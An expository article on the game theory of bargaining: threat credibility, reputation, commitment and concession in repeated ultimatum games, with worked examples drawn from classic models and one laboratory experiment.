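# Cooperation and threat credibility among learning agents in repeated bargaining

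## What makes a threat credible in bargaining, and what does repetition change?

In bargaining, two or more parties settle how to divide something that none of them can have without the others' agreement. Much of a party's power comes from its ability to refuse a deal, though refusing usually hurts everyone involved. Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, treat such a refusal as a threat. A player would still want to carry out some threats when the moment came, but other threats work only as long as nobody tests them. Theorists worked out this distinction for players who reason ahead without error, but many real bargainers, including people and trial-and-error programs, learn from experience instead.

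Researchers usually study the problem with the ultimatum game, which the economist John Harsanyi described in 1961. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum, here 10 units. If the other player, the responder, accepts, each gets the proposed share. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Game theorists call what each side gets without a deal the disagreement outcome.

### A single round

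The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first. Apt and Simon (2022) write it as an algorithm in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. The algorithm finds a decision point after which the game ends whatever the player does, replaces that point with the outcome that is best for the player deciding there, and repeats until no decisions remain.

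In the ultimatum game, a responder offered 1 gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Accepting is also better at every higher offer, so a responder who cares only about their own payoff accepts any positive offer. The proposer can work this out, and so offers as little as possible.

In *Subgame Perfect Application*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham analyse the game with a sum of 10 and point out that a responder offered 0 gets nothing either way, so may accept, refuse or choose at random. The proposer then offers 0 or 1, depending on what the responder would do at 0. To avoid this tie, offers from here on are whole numbers from 1 upwards, and the solution is an offer of 1, which the responder accepts.

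Suppose the responder announces that it will refuse any offer below 5, and the proposer believes this and offers 5. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A proposer who offers less gets nothing, and one who offers more keeps less than 5. The responder already receives 5 and gains nothing from a different rule. The same reasoning works for a demand of 3 or 8, so Nash equilibrium rules out almost no division. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) use a sum of 40 in *Learning To Be Imperfect* and find forty such equilibria, one for each possible offer.

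A responder who announces "I refuse less than 5" loses nothing unless the proposer tests the threat. If the proposer offers 2, refusing leaves the responder with 0 instead of 2. The threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium only because nobody tests it. Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from the set of strategies after any history, including histories that never occur in play. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some decision point onward. A threat is credible if its maker would still find it worthwhile to carry out when the time came. In a single round, the plan to refuse 2 fails this test. Of the forty equilibria that Gale and colleagues count, only the one with an offer of 1 is subgame perfect.

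In the mini-ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between a high and a low offer. *Ultimatum game* (2023) describes two Nash equilibria. In the first, the proposer offers low and the responder accepts any offer, while in the second, the proposer offers high and the responder accepts only a high offer. The responder's threat to refuse a low offer is not credible, although people in experiments frequently play that way.

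### The responder's threat and the proposer's threat

In an ultimatum game, the responder threatens to refuse a low offer, and the proposer threatens to make no better one. In a single round, the rules enforce the proposer's threat by ending the game after a refusal. Without such rules, the responder can doubt that a "take it or leave it" offer is final, just as the proposer can doubt that the responder will refuse a low one. A proposer whose offer of 2 was refused has nothing, and would do better to offer 3 or even 5 than to walk away.

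A proposer gains a great deal from being able to make a final offer. Suppose instead that the responder can refuse and make one counter-offer in the next round, after which the game ends. That round is another ultimatum game with the roles exchanged, so the responder would offer 1 and keep 9. Players usually value later payoffs less, and theorists express this with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, the 9 units that the responder can get by waiting are worth 8.1 now. The proposer must therefore offer 9 in the first round to get an acceptance, and keeps 1 instead of the 9 it would have kept without the counter-offer.

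A responder drops the threat to refuse by accepting offers that they used to turn down, after refusals have failed to bring better ones, and this leaves the low split in place. A proposer drops the threat of a final offer by raising it after a refusal, which increases the responder's share. The claim that players "learn to abandon empty threats" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose threats they were.

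The two players also lose unequal amounts from a refusal. If the responder turns down 2 out of 10, the responder loses 2 and the proposer loses 8. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) mention this imbalance in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* when they describe responders who punish small offers. The imbalance doesn't make a threat to refuse more credible in a single round, because the responder still loses 2 by refusing, but it matters a good deal once the players meet again.

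### Thresholds fixed in advance

A responder's strategy specifies an answer to every possible offer. With ten possible offers there are 1,024 such strategies, including strange ones that accept 3 but refuse 7. Modellers usually replace the full strategy with one number, the acceptance threshold, which is the smallest offer the responder will accept. Gale and colleagues do this for their sum of 40. Nowak and colleagues describe each player by two numbers, the offer they make as proposer and the least they accept as responder. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026), both players move at the same time in every round, one choosing an offer and the other a demand.

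The simplification can change the game as well as shorten the list of strategies. A responder who has seen an offer of 2 can still drop the threat and accept. If the responder had to fix a threshold of 5 beforehand, the refusal is automatic, which gives the responder a commitment that the original rules do not provide.

The mini-ultimatum game with offers of 5 and 2 makes the difference visible. Each cell gives the proposer's payoff and then the responder's.

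| | Responder's threshold is 5 | Responder's threshold is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Proposer offers 2 | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, an offer of 5 against a threshold of 5 is a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame-perfect, because the only subgame is the whole game. A weaker objection is that a threshold of 2 weakly dominates a threshold of 5, since it never does worse for the responder and does better whenever the offer is low. A proposer who is sure that the responder will avoid dominated strategies therefore still offers 2. Gale and colleagues accept this reasoning but doubt that it predicts behaviour, because they think observed play comes from trial and error. Either way, when a model with fixed thresholds produces fair splits, some of that fairness may come from the commitment rather than from anything the players worked out or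 learned.

### When repeated refusal pays

When the same two players play repeatedly, with a new sum of 10 each round and the roles unchanged, Mandal and colleagues point out that the responder can reject low offers early on in the hope of better ones later. They treat δ as the probability that another round takes place, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99.

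Suppose a proposer offers 2 but will switch permanently to 5 after k refusals. With discount factor δ, a responder who always accepts gets 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A responder who holds out gets nothing for k rounds and 5 in every round after that, worth 5δᵏ/(1 − δ). Holding out is better when δᵏ > 0.4, which at δ = 0.9 means up to eight refusals. Always accepting is then worth 20, while holding out is worth 45 if the proposer yields after one refusal, about 21.5 after eight, and about 19.4 after nine.

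The general condition needs two quantities. Let c be what the responder loses with each refusal and g what they gain per round once the proposer has conceded. The refusals cost c(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹), which equals c(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). The later gains are worth gδᵏ/(1 − δ). The gains exceed the costs when

δᵏ > c/(c + g).

In the example, c is 2 and g is 3, which again gives 0.4. The table shows the largest number of refusals that is still worthwhile when the proposer will eventually move to 5.

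| δ | Expected rounds | Standing offer 1 | Standing offer 2 | Standing offer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 31 | 17 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 160 | 91 | 22 |

The lower the standing offer, the longer it is worth refusing, because the responder gives up less by refusing and gains more if the offer improves. Some entries are larger than the expected number of rounds because even a small chance that the game lasts long enough can justify refusing. If it does last that long, it may continue for a long time at 5.

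A responder rarely knows k, so suppose instead that the proposer concedes after each refusal with the same probability p. Refusing is then worthwhile when p > c(1 − δ)/(gδ). At δ = 0.9 and an offer of 2, this threshold is about 7.4 percent, which is fairly low. The formula does not include past refusals or the losses from them, so a responder who has refused ten times without result should stop only if those failures have lowered their estimate of p.

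All of this describes a best reply to a proposer who will concede. It is not an equilibrium, because it doesn't explain why the proposer would concede. A proposer who will move to 5 after eight refusals wastes eight rounds and would do better to offer 5 at the start, while one who expects the responder to give up might do better never to move.

The same inequality applies to the proposer. A proposer who offers 5 at once keeps 5 in every round. One who keeps offering 2 to a responder who will refuse k times and then submit gets nothing for k rounds and 8 per round afterwards. Holding out is therefore worthwhile when δᵏ > 5/8, which at δ = 0.9 allows at most four refusals, compared with eight for the responder. The limits differ because winning the dispute is worth 3 more per round to either side, but the proposer forgoes 5 in each refused round and the responder only 2. Applying either limit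 requires a guess about when the other side will stop, which this calculation does not provide. The guess could come, for example, from a suspicion that the responder is a committed type, a player who follows a fixed demand even when doing so lowers its payoff.

### Patience, the folk theorem and the last round

Repetition can also make refusal credible in the strict sense. In one pair of strategies that does this, the proposer offers 5 in every round and the responder refuses anything less. If the responder ever accepts less than 5, the proposer offers 1 from then on and the responder takes it.

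Suppose the proposer departs from this and offers 4. If the responder accepts, it gets 4 now and 1 in each later round. If it refuses, it gets nothing now and 5 in each later round. The extra 4 per later round is worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least 4 whenever δ is at least 0.5. The responder then does well to refuse 4, and has even more reason to refuse 3 or 2, so a low offer only wastes a round. Refusing is worthwhile because it protects the responder's reputation, meaning what others expect of a player because of past behaviour, and a single acceptance would lower every later offer from 5 to 1.

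Subgame perfection also requires the players to be willing to continue the low offers after the responder has given in. They are willing because an offer of 1 is the single-round solution, and, as *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) explains, playing a Nash equilibrium of the single round after every history is always subgame-perfect in the repeated game. Other punishments can fail this requirement. The same paper gives a game in which both players cooperate until one defects and then never cooperate again, and these strategies are an equilibrium along the expected path but not after a defection.

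The same construction works for numbers other than 5. With 8, the responder sacrifices at most 7 now to protect 7 per round later, which again requires δ of at least 0.5, and the threshold is the same with 2. An offer of 1 in every round is also an equilibrium, at any δ. This is a small case of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If players care enough about the future, almost any division that gives each of them more than the minimum the other could force on them is the outcome of some equilibrium. Patience therefore makes an even split possible, along with nearly every uneven one, so predicting the split requires other information, such as the players' expectations, their habits or the way they learn.

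More patience does not strengthen every threat. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) reports that, in a bargaining game between two learning programs, a valuable future can make punishment less attractive. A valuable future gives a player something to protect, but the player also loses more by punishing if that delays the return to profitable agreement.

The argument for credible refusal fails if both players know which round is last. Suppose they know that they will play exactly twenty rounds. In round 20, refusing cannot bring better offers later, so the responder accepts an offer of 1 whatever has happened before. Refusing in round 19 therefore cannot improve the offer in round 20, and the responder accepts 1 there as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so a game of any known length has the same solution as a single round. If the end is uncertain and every round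 may be followed by another, this reasoning cannot start because there is no known final round to work backwards from.

This unravelling depends on the rules of the game more than its usual statement suggests. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare states the general result for games whose single round has one Nash equilibrium, but the ultimatum game has many. The argument still holds here because the responder sees each offer before answering, which leaves one subgame-perfect outcome per round. If the responder instead fixes a threshold before each offer, a split of 5 and 5 is an equilibrium of every round, including the last, so it can be sustained even when the players know which round is last. Allowing offers of zero also weakens the argument. A single round then has two subgame-perfect outcomes, in which the responder gets 0 or 1, and patient players in a long game can use the outcome of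 1 to reward the responder for having refused earlier. The lecture describes this method in general terms, with a good later equilibrium as the reward and a bad one as the punishment.

### Players that learn

The discussion so far assumes players who know the rules, work out what the other side will do at every decision point and choose accordingly. A learning agent instead acts, receives a payoff and adjusts how it chooses so that actions with high payoffs become more frequent. Gale and colleagues model such an agent as having a playing mode, in which it applies its current decision rule, and a learning mode, in which a fixed learning rule revises the decision rule between games. *Learning in Games* (1995) likewise applies very simple models of adaptation to experimental data, including data from an ultimatum game. A learning agent may settle into an equilibrium, but that equilibrium need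 not be subgame-perfect. If proposers have stopped offering 2, the agent gets no experience of accepting 2, so its habit of refusing 2 can persist.

Threats that fail Selten's test can therefore still work among learners. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one neural network learned to make offers while another learned to answer them. Once the answering network began to refuse some deals, the offering network conceded value and the split became fairer. Refusing left the answering network worse off too, so a perfectly rational player would not have done it. The offers still improved because the offering network adjusted to how often its offers failed, without calculating whether the refusals made sense.

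## How much can a reputation for refusing low offers be worth?

A proposer who reasons ahead may still give in to refusals if they are unsure what kind of responder they face. Economists worked this out in the early 1980s while trying to solve a puzzle about competition between shops.

### The chain-store paradox

In a puzzle Selten published in 1978, a chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town one local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, and each sees what happened earlier. If a rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs both sides money. The chain's obvious plan is to fight the first few rivals so that the others stay away.

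Backward induction rules this plan out, just as it rules out refusals in a repeated ultimatum game of known length. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain shares that market, and by the same reasoning every earlier one. Every competitor can foresee this and opens a shop. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how odd it is that a competitor who has watched the chain fight every earlier rival must still be certain that the chain will share the market.

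If the responder always accepts the high offer, the mini-ultimatum game with offers of 5 and 2 has the same structure as the chain-store model in Kreps and Wilson (1982), *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. Offering 2 corresponds to opening a shop, and refusing it corresponds to starting a price war. The payoffs in the model reduce to two numbers. The first is the probability of a fight at which the newcomer breaks even. For the proposer this is 3/8, because a low offer, compared with a high offer, gains 3 if the responder accepts and loses 5 if the responder refuses. The second is the defender's gain from being left alone divided by the cost of a fight. For the responder this is 3/2, because a high offer brings 3 more than a low one and a refusal costs 2. Kreps and Wilson's results apply to the mini-ultimatum game with these two numbers.

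### A small doubt about the responder

Kreps and Wilson resolve the paradox by making the newcomers slightly unsure about the chain. In the mini-ultimatum game, suppose the proposer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the responder is a committed type who refuses 2 every time. Otherwise the responder is flexible, and would rather have 2 than nothing in any single round. A responder who accepts 2 reveals that they are flexible, and the proposer then offers 2 in every remaining round.

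Suppose that two rounds remain and the proposer has just offered 2. In equilibrium, a flexible responder refuses with probability 5/27, or about 18.5 percent, because neither always accepting nor always refusing is stable. If flexible responders always accepted, a refusal would prove commitment and the proposer would offer 5 in the last round. A flexible responder would then want to refuse, giving up 2 now to get 3 more in the last round. If flexible responders always refused, the proposer would learn nothing from a refusal and would offer 2 again, so a responder who refused would lose 2 and gain nothing.

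Out of 300 responders, all 30 committed ones refuse, and so do 50 of the 270 flexible ones. A refusal therefore raises the proposer's estimate of the chance that the responder is committed from 10 percent to 30/80, or 37.5 percent. At that chance, a low offer in the last round is worth 0.625 × 8 = 5 to the proposer, the same as a high one, and the proposer makes the high offer two-thirds of the time. This gives the flexible responder an expected gain of 2 in the last round, which exactly equals what it lost by refusing. In Kreps and Wilson's own example, where the break-even chance is 1/2 and three rounds remain, one fight raises the estimate from 10 to 25 percent.

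The threat is stronger when more rounds remain. With n rounds left, the proposer offers 5 whenever the chance of commitment exceeds (3/8)ⁿ. A chance of 10 percent is enough with three rounds left, and a chance of one in a thousand is enough with eight. If the proposer starts a 100-round game believing that chance is one in a thousand, a flexible responder gets 5 in each of the first 93 rounds without refusing anything. If the proposer is certain that the responder is flexible, the responder gets 2 in every round. The reputation is therefore worth almost 3 per round in a long enough game, however small the initial chance of commitment.

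These calculations leave out discounting. Kreps and Wilson find that a little discounting changes only the details, but a flexible player gives in at the first challenge if the discount factor is low enough. With offers of 5 and 2, this happens below δ = 0.4, the same threshold below which even one refusal is unprofitable under the earlier inequality for repeated refusal. Kreps and Wilson also show that the result is the same whether the defender meets a series of opponents or one opponent throughout, as long as everyone knows the opponents' payoffs.

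Milgrom and Roberts model a different doubt, in which newcomers suspect that the chain may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. As this suspicion shrinks, the chance of a price war falls to zero, but the chance that fear of one deters a newcomer does not. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with a further argument, in which every newcomer knows that the chain would rather share, but none is sure that the others know it. The chain may then fight to keep up its reputation with the rest.

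### What a patient responder can guarantee

The results so far describe one equilibrium under one kind of doubt. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives a minimum payoff that holds in every Nash equilibrium. In its model, a long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows the history. If there is some chance that the long-lived player is committed to the strategy it would most like to commit to, a flexible player who is patient enough earns at least close to what that commitment would earn.

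Their proof counts surprises. A proposer who plays only once offers 2 only if they put the chance of a refusal at 3/8 or less. If the responder then refuses, Bayes' rule multiplies the estimated chance of commitment by at least 8/3. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this can happen only a limited number of times. Write μ for the initial chance of commitment and π for the chance of refusal above which the proposer offers high. The number of low offers, k, is then at most ln μ / ln π. As restated by Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, the long-lived player's average payoff per round is at least

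(1 − δᵏ) × (worst payoff) + δᵏ × (commitment payoff).

The formula assumes the worst case, in which all k low offers come at the start. In the mini-ultimatum game the worst payoff is 0 and the commitment payoff is 5, which gives the following guarantees.

| Initial chance of commitment | Most low offers the responder must refuse | Guaranteed average at δ = 0.9 | Guaranteed average at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
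| 10% | 2 | 4.05 | 4.90 |
| 1% | 4 | 3.28 | 4.80 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 2.39 | 4.66 |

A responder who accepts every low offer is guaranteed only 2. At δ = 0.9 and a chance of one in a thousand, a reputation for refusing low offers guarantees barely more.

A reputation for larger demands takes longer to establish. If the high offer were 9 instead of 5, the proposer would keep only 1 by making it, so it would gamble on an offer of 2 even when the chance of a refusal was as high as 7/8. Each refusal would then surprise the proposer much less, and if the proposer initially saw a 1 percent chance that the responder was committed, the responder might have to refuse 34 times. The guarantee is still about 6.4 at δ = 0.99, but only 0.25 at δ = 0.9, so an impatient responder is better off with a reputation for modest demands.

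A responder can build a reputation only when there is a low offer to refuse. Committed and flexible responders both accept 5, so a proposer who offers 5 learns nothing about which type they face, and fifty rounds of such offers leave the responder's reputation unchanged. Levine and Fudenberg have to modify their result when the players move in turn, because an opponent may then be unable to tell one strategy from another. In Schmidt's example, a seller would deliver good quality, but the buyer never buys and so never finds out, and the seller cannot earn the reputation.

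In the mini-ultimatum game this does no harm, because a proposer who leaves the threat untested has already offered 5. In the full ultimatum game it could, because a proposer might suspect that anyone who refuses 2 would also refuse 5. The proposer would then see no point in raising the offer and might keep offering 2, hoping that the responder will eventually accept it. The responder would gladly accept 5 but never gets the chance to show it.

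### When the proposer is patient too

A proposer who will play many rounds has more reasons to make a low offer. They may expect a refusal but still want to learn what the responder will do later, or they may be building their own reputation. They may also fear what will happen if they change course.

In Schmidt's example of this fear, two players both do best by coordinating on the same pair of actions, which gives the first player a payoff of 10 per round. There is a 10 percent chance that the first player is committed to its part, and another 10 percent chance that it is indifferent between its actions. In one equilibrium, the second player chooses the wrong action every twentieth round. It expects the first player to do its part in those rounds too, but keeps to the pattern because an indifferent first player would permanently punish any departure. The first player therefore averages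 9.5 instead of 10, and being more patient does not raise this average.

The published version, Schmidt (1993), proves that a guarantee like Levine and Fudenberg's holds again in games of "conflicting interests". In these games, the strategy one player would most like to commit to holds the other to its minimax payoff, the lowest that anyone can force on it, so the other player risks nothing worse by giving way. The mini-ultimatum game qualifies if the responder always accepts the high offer, because the proposer can then always secure 5 and can get no more than 5 from a responder who refuses offers of 2. The full game does not quite qualify, because a responder who refused every offer would leave the proposer with nothing. Schmidt notes the same difficulty with any division of a fixed sum, since the two sides must cooperate at least enough to reach a deal.

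The guarantee now also requires the player with the reputation to be sufficiently more patient than the opponent, because a patient opponent is willing to test the reputation more often. If both players might be committed, they cannot both get the terms they want, and the advantage goes to the one who is much more patient or much more likely to be committed. Schmidt's bounds do not determine the outcome when the two are about equally patient.

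### Two incompatible demands

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) analyze how two players divide a sum of size 1 when both may be committed to their demands. Player 1 demands a share a₁ and player 2 a share a₂, and the demands add up to more than 1. With probability zᵢ, player i is a committed type who always makes this demand, accepts any offer that meets it and refuses everything else. Otherwise the player is flexible and can imitate the committed type for as long as it likes before conceding, which means accepting what the other's demand leaves over. Player i discounts the future at rate rᵢ, so a payoff at time t is worth e^(−rᵢt) of its face value. A rate of 0.1 corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9 per unit of time.

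Abreu and Gul justify limiting players to holding out or conceding. When offers are frequent, a player who proposes anything in between reveals that it is flexible. Its opponent can then keep pretending to be committed, and the first player does best to concede almost immediately. For the same reason, the order and timing of offers hardly matter, provided that both players can make them often.

The players therefore wait each other out, in what game theorists call a war of attrition. Consider player j deciding whether to wait a little longer. Conceding now brings 1 − aᵢ, so delay costs rⱼ(1 − aᵢ) per unit of time. If player i concedes first, player j gets aⱼ instead, which is better by a₁ + a₂ − 1. Player j is willing to keep waiting, without strictly preferring to, only if player i concedes at the rate

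λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

Only flexible players concede, so a player looks more likely to be committed the longer it holds out. For player i, this perceived probability rises from zᵢ to 1 over a time Tᵢ = −ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ.

In equilibrium, both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. If player 1's reached certainty first, a flexible player 2 would have no reason to wait and would concede immediately. A flexible player 1 who foresaw this would stop conceding shortly beforehand, which contradicts the constant concession rate. The player whose reputation would take longer to reach certainty must therefore concede at the start with some probability. If it does not concede then, the other player thinks it more likely to be committed, and from then on the two reputations rise together. When player 2 is the slower one, it concedes at the start with probability 1 − z₂e^(λ₂T₁).

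Suppose that both players demand 0.6 and discount at rate 0.1, and that player 1 is committed with probability 0.10 and player 2 with probability 0.01. Each concedes at rate 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2. Player 1 would need 11.5 units of time to establish its reputation and player 2 would need 23.0, so player 2 concedes at once with probability 0.9. If it does not, the probability that it is committed rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the same as player 1's. A flexible player 1 can expect 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a flexible player 2 can expect 0.40.

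With equal rates, how often player 2 concedes at the start depends only on the ratio of the two chances, so chances of 0.001 and 0.0001 would give the same 0.9. The next table changes player 1's demand or patience and holds everything else fixed, including the 10 percent chance that player 1 is committed to whatever it demands.

| Change | Player 1's rate | Player 2's rate | Who concedes at once | Flexible players' payoffs (1, 2) |
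|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | Player 2, probability 0.90 | 0.58, 0.40 |
| Player 1 demands 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.13 | Player 2, probability 0.78 | 0.64, 0.30 |
| Player 1 demands 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Nobody | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Player 1 demands 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Player 1, probability 0.68 | 0.40, 0.44 |
| Player 1 discounts at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Nobody | 0.40, 0.40 |

Player 1 gains a little from demanding 0.7 but loses its whole advantage at 0.8. A greedier player has to concede more slowly to keep the other side willing to wait, so its reputation also grows more slowly. Doubling player 1's discount rate also eliminates its advantage, even though player 1 is still ten times as likely as player 2 to be committed.

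Most of the waste in this model comes from delay. If both players in the original case had a 10 percent chance of being committed, neither would concede at the start, and a flexible player could expect only 0.4. At least a fifth of the sum would be lost, although the chance that both are committed and never agree is only 1 percent.

The repeated ultimatum game fits this model fairly well if each refusal wastes a round and whoever gives way first accepts the other's split from then on. Suppose the proposer insists on keeping 8 out of 10, the responder insists on 5, both discount at 0.1, and each has a 1 percent chance of being committed. The proposer's reputation would take 69 units of time to establish and the responder's about 28, so the proposer concedes at once with probability 0.94. The proposer is the weaker side because it passes up 5 in every refused round, while the responder passes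 up only 2. Under these assumptions, a responder who demands an even split will usually get it immediately.

In Abreu and Gul's model, delay disappears as the chance of commitment on both sides shrinks towards zero. If a flexible player has many possible demands to imitate, the shares become inversely proportional to the players' discount rates, so equally patient players split the sum evenly. The folk theorem allowed almost any division, but here a vanishingly small chance of commitment on each side is enough to select one. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021) show that the terms can change when players can threaten to have an outsider settle the dispute. Such ultimatums can help or hurt a player, because they can speed up or slow down the growth of its reputation.

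### Commitments that a player can withdraw

The committed types above never back down, however much they lose by it. A negotiator who announces a final offer can usually back down, but with some embarrassment or a penalty. The idea that a bargainer can gain by restricting its own options goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), and Vincent Crawford turned it into a formal model in 1982. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) review this work in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* and stress that much depends on how hard a commitment is to revoke.

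Suppose a responder announces a minimum of 5 and will lose C by accepting less. An offer of 4 is then worth 4 − C to them, so the announcement is credible against every lower offer only if C is greater than 4. If C is 3, the responder would still take 4 and end up with 1. The same reasoning applies to a proposer who calls an offer of 2 final and will lose C by raising it. If the responder refuses and the rules allow another offer, raising the offer to 5 leaves the proposer with 5 − C, while walking away leaves nothing. The first offer is therefore final only if C is greater than 5. A responder who knows that C is less than 5 can refuse the 2 and wait for something better.

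If everyone knows these costs in advance, nobody needs to make a threat they will have to withdraw. Chlaß and Miettinen note that in such models the players reach an efficient agreement, and commitment usually affects only who gets how much. In their game the players divide 12 euros, and without a deal the proposer gets 2 and the responder gets nothing. A responder who can commit irrevocably before the offer should demand 10 and get it, although real players demand a good deal less. The proposer gains nothing from committing at the same time, since it can wait to see the demand and then offer exactly that.

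Deadlock becomes possible when a commitment may fail. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen in which both sides may have to attempt aggressive, incompatible commitments.

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* explains that players in that model can commit only before negotiations begin, and that their attempts may fail.

Suppose two players would normally split 10 evenly, but each can first try to commit to demanding 9, which would leave the other 1. Each attempt independently has a 70 percent chance of success. If the other player doesn't try, a player who tries expects 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8 instead of 5. If the other player does try, a player expects 2.55 from trying as well and 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 from holding back. Each player therefore does better by trying, whatever the other does, but when both try, there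 is a 49 percent chance that both succeed and get nothing.

Commitments can also lapse. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model commitments that lapse at random, after which a player can make a new one. Both sides start with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment has lapsed. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

In the reputation models, a proposer who raises a "final" offer at all shows that it is flexible. In Abreu and Gul's model, it then gives in to the responder's full demand almost at once. If the responder demands 5, a proposer who moves from 2 to 3 should expect to end up at 5. Gradual concessions, which are common in real haggling, need some other explanation, such as doubt about what the responder would settle for.

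### Which committed types?

The main objection to all these models is that they predict very little, because the answer depends on which committed types the modeller allows. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin made this point in 1986 with a version of the folk theorem. According to Schmidt, they showed that almost any division can be an equilibrium outcome if the players are patient, the game is long and the modeller chooses a suitable strange type and gives it a suitable small probability.

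Schmidt replies that Fudenberg and Maskin choose one strange type for each outcome they want to explain, whereas a player who is unsure about an opponent should allow for many types at once. In games of conflicting interests, the guarantee for a player who is patient enough holds whatever other types are possible, as long as the right committed type is among them. Fudenberg had argued in 1990 that an equilibrium built on a strange type survives in a game of given length if the other types are rare enough relative to it. Schmidt accepts this but points out that the equilibrium breaks down as the game gets longer. Schmidt's reply is a good defence for the mini-ultimatum game but a weaker one for the full game, which does not quite have conflicting interests.

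Abreu and Gul acknowledge the objection that their result rests on a slight chance of irrational behaviour. They answer that a theory of bargaining can plausibly rest on such a chance, because a small initial doubt can grow into a strong belief as the players watch each other. Their even split between equally patient players also does not depend on the exact probability of each demand, provided that there are enough demands. But they admit that other kinds of type could upset the result. For example, a type might demand a certain share but be willing to accept 80 percent of it. The opponent could then offer the 80 percent, which the stubborn type would accept but a flexible player might refuse in order to bargain for more. Abreu and Gul think that a rich enough set of types might restore their result, but they do not prove it.

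In the ultimatum game, the types of responder that proposers believe exist limit how much a responder can gain from a reputation. If proposers believe that some people insist on 5 but nobody insists on 9, a responder can gain by refusing 2 and so appearing to be one of them. Refusing 5 would not make the responder look like any committed type the proposer has in mind, so the proposer would have no reason to offer more.

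## Do people build such reputations, and do they give them up?

In the reputation models, flexible responders refuse low offers only to get better ones later, but real responders also refuse when there is no later round. Werner Güth and two colleagues ran the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982, and researchers have since repeated the single-round game many times, mostly with similar results. Chlaß and Miettinen put the average offer at 40 to 50 percent of the sum and note that responders are very likely to refuse offers of 20 percent or less.

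A refusal in a one-round game cannot improve any later offer, so it suggests a taste for fairness. Some responders may dislike the unequal split itself, while others may want to punish the person who proposed it. In a repeated game, responders may also refuse to teach proposers to offer more, which is called strategic teaching or deterrence. Because all these motives lead to the same refusal, an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to vary whether proposers can learn from a refusal while keeping the split and the cost of refusing the same.

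### Refusals that proposers cannot see

*Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 2002) reports an experiment with 192 participants in Bonn and Jerusalem. They played a mini-ultimatum game in which proposers offered either 5 or 2 out of 10, and responders could refuse only the low offer. Each of the twelve sessions had eight proposers and eight responders, who played eight rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In six sessions, proposers saw each response immediately. In the other six, they saw only a question mark and learned their total earnings at the end. From this total they could work out how often responders had refused, but not when or which ones.

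Because no pair met twice, no responder could build a personal reputation. But a refusal could still make a proposer more generous towards the next responder, so responders as a group could gain a reputation for toughness. Each responder who refused would give up an offer, while other responders would get the benefit.

Averaged over the sessions, responders refused 22.5 percent of low offers when proposers could not see the response and 40.6 percent when they could. At face value, this means a little over half of the refusals in the visible sessions were not meant to teach proposers. However, the evidence for a difference is weaker than its size suggests, because the rates in the visible sessions ranged from 10 to 80 percent, and chance alone would produce a gap like this about 9 percent of the time if visibility made no difference.

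Responders might also refuse more often in the visible sessions because they enjoy letting the proposer know about the punishment. That enjoyment should last until the final round, whereas teaching becomes less useful as fewer rounds remain. Abbink and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of session in the last two rounds, which supports the teaching explanation. They also report that the refusal rate in the visible sessions fell from 39.8 percent in the first four rounds to 29.1 percent in the last four. But those figures pool all the low offers, and proposers in the toughest groups made few low offers later on, so those groups count for less in the later figure. If each session counts equally, the decline is more modest, from about 43 to 38 percent, and in one session the rate rose slightly.

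The refusals did influence proposers, who switched to the equal offer 44 percent of the time after a refusal (35 of 79 cases) and 11 percent of the time after an acceptance (16 of 140). But the influence often faded, since a low offer followed 46 percent of all equal offers. Even if the refusal caused the whole difference of 33 percentage points, the next responder would gain only about 1 unit on average (0.33 × 3), while the responder who refused lost 2. The effect would have to last several rounds for the group to recover that loss.

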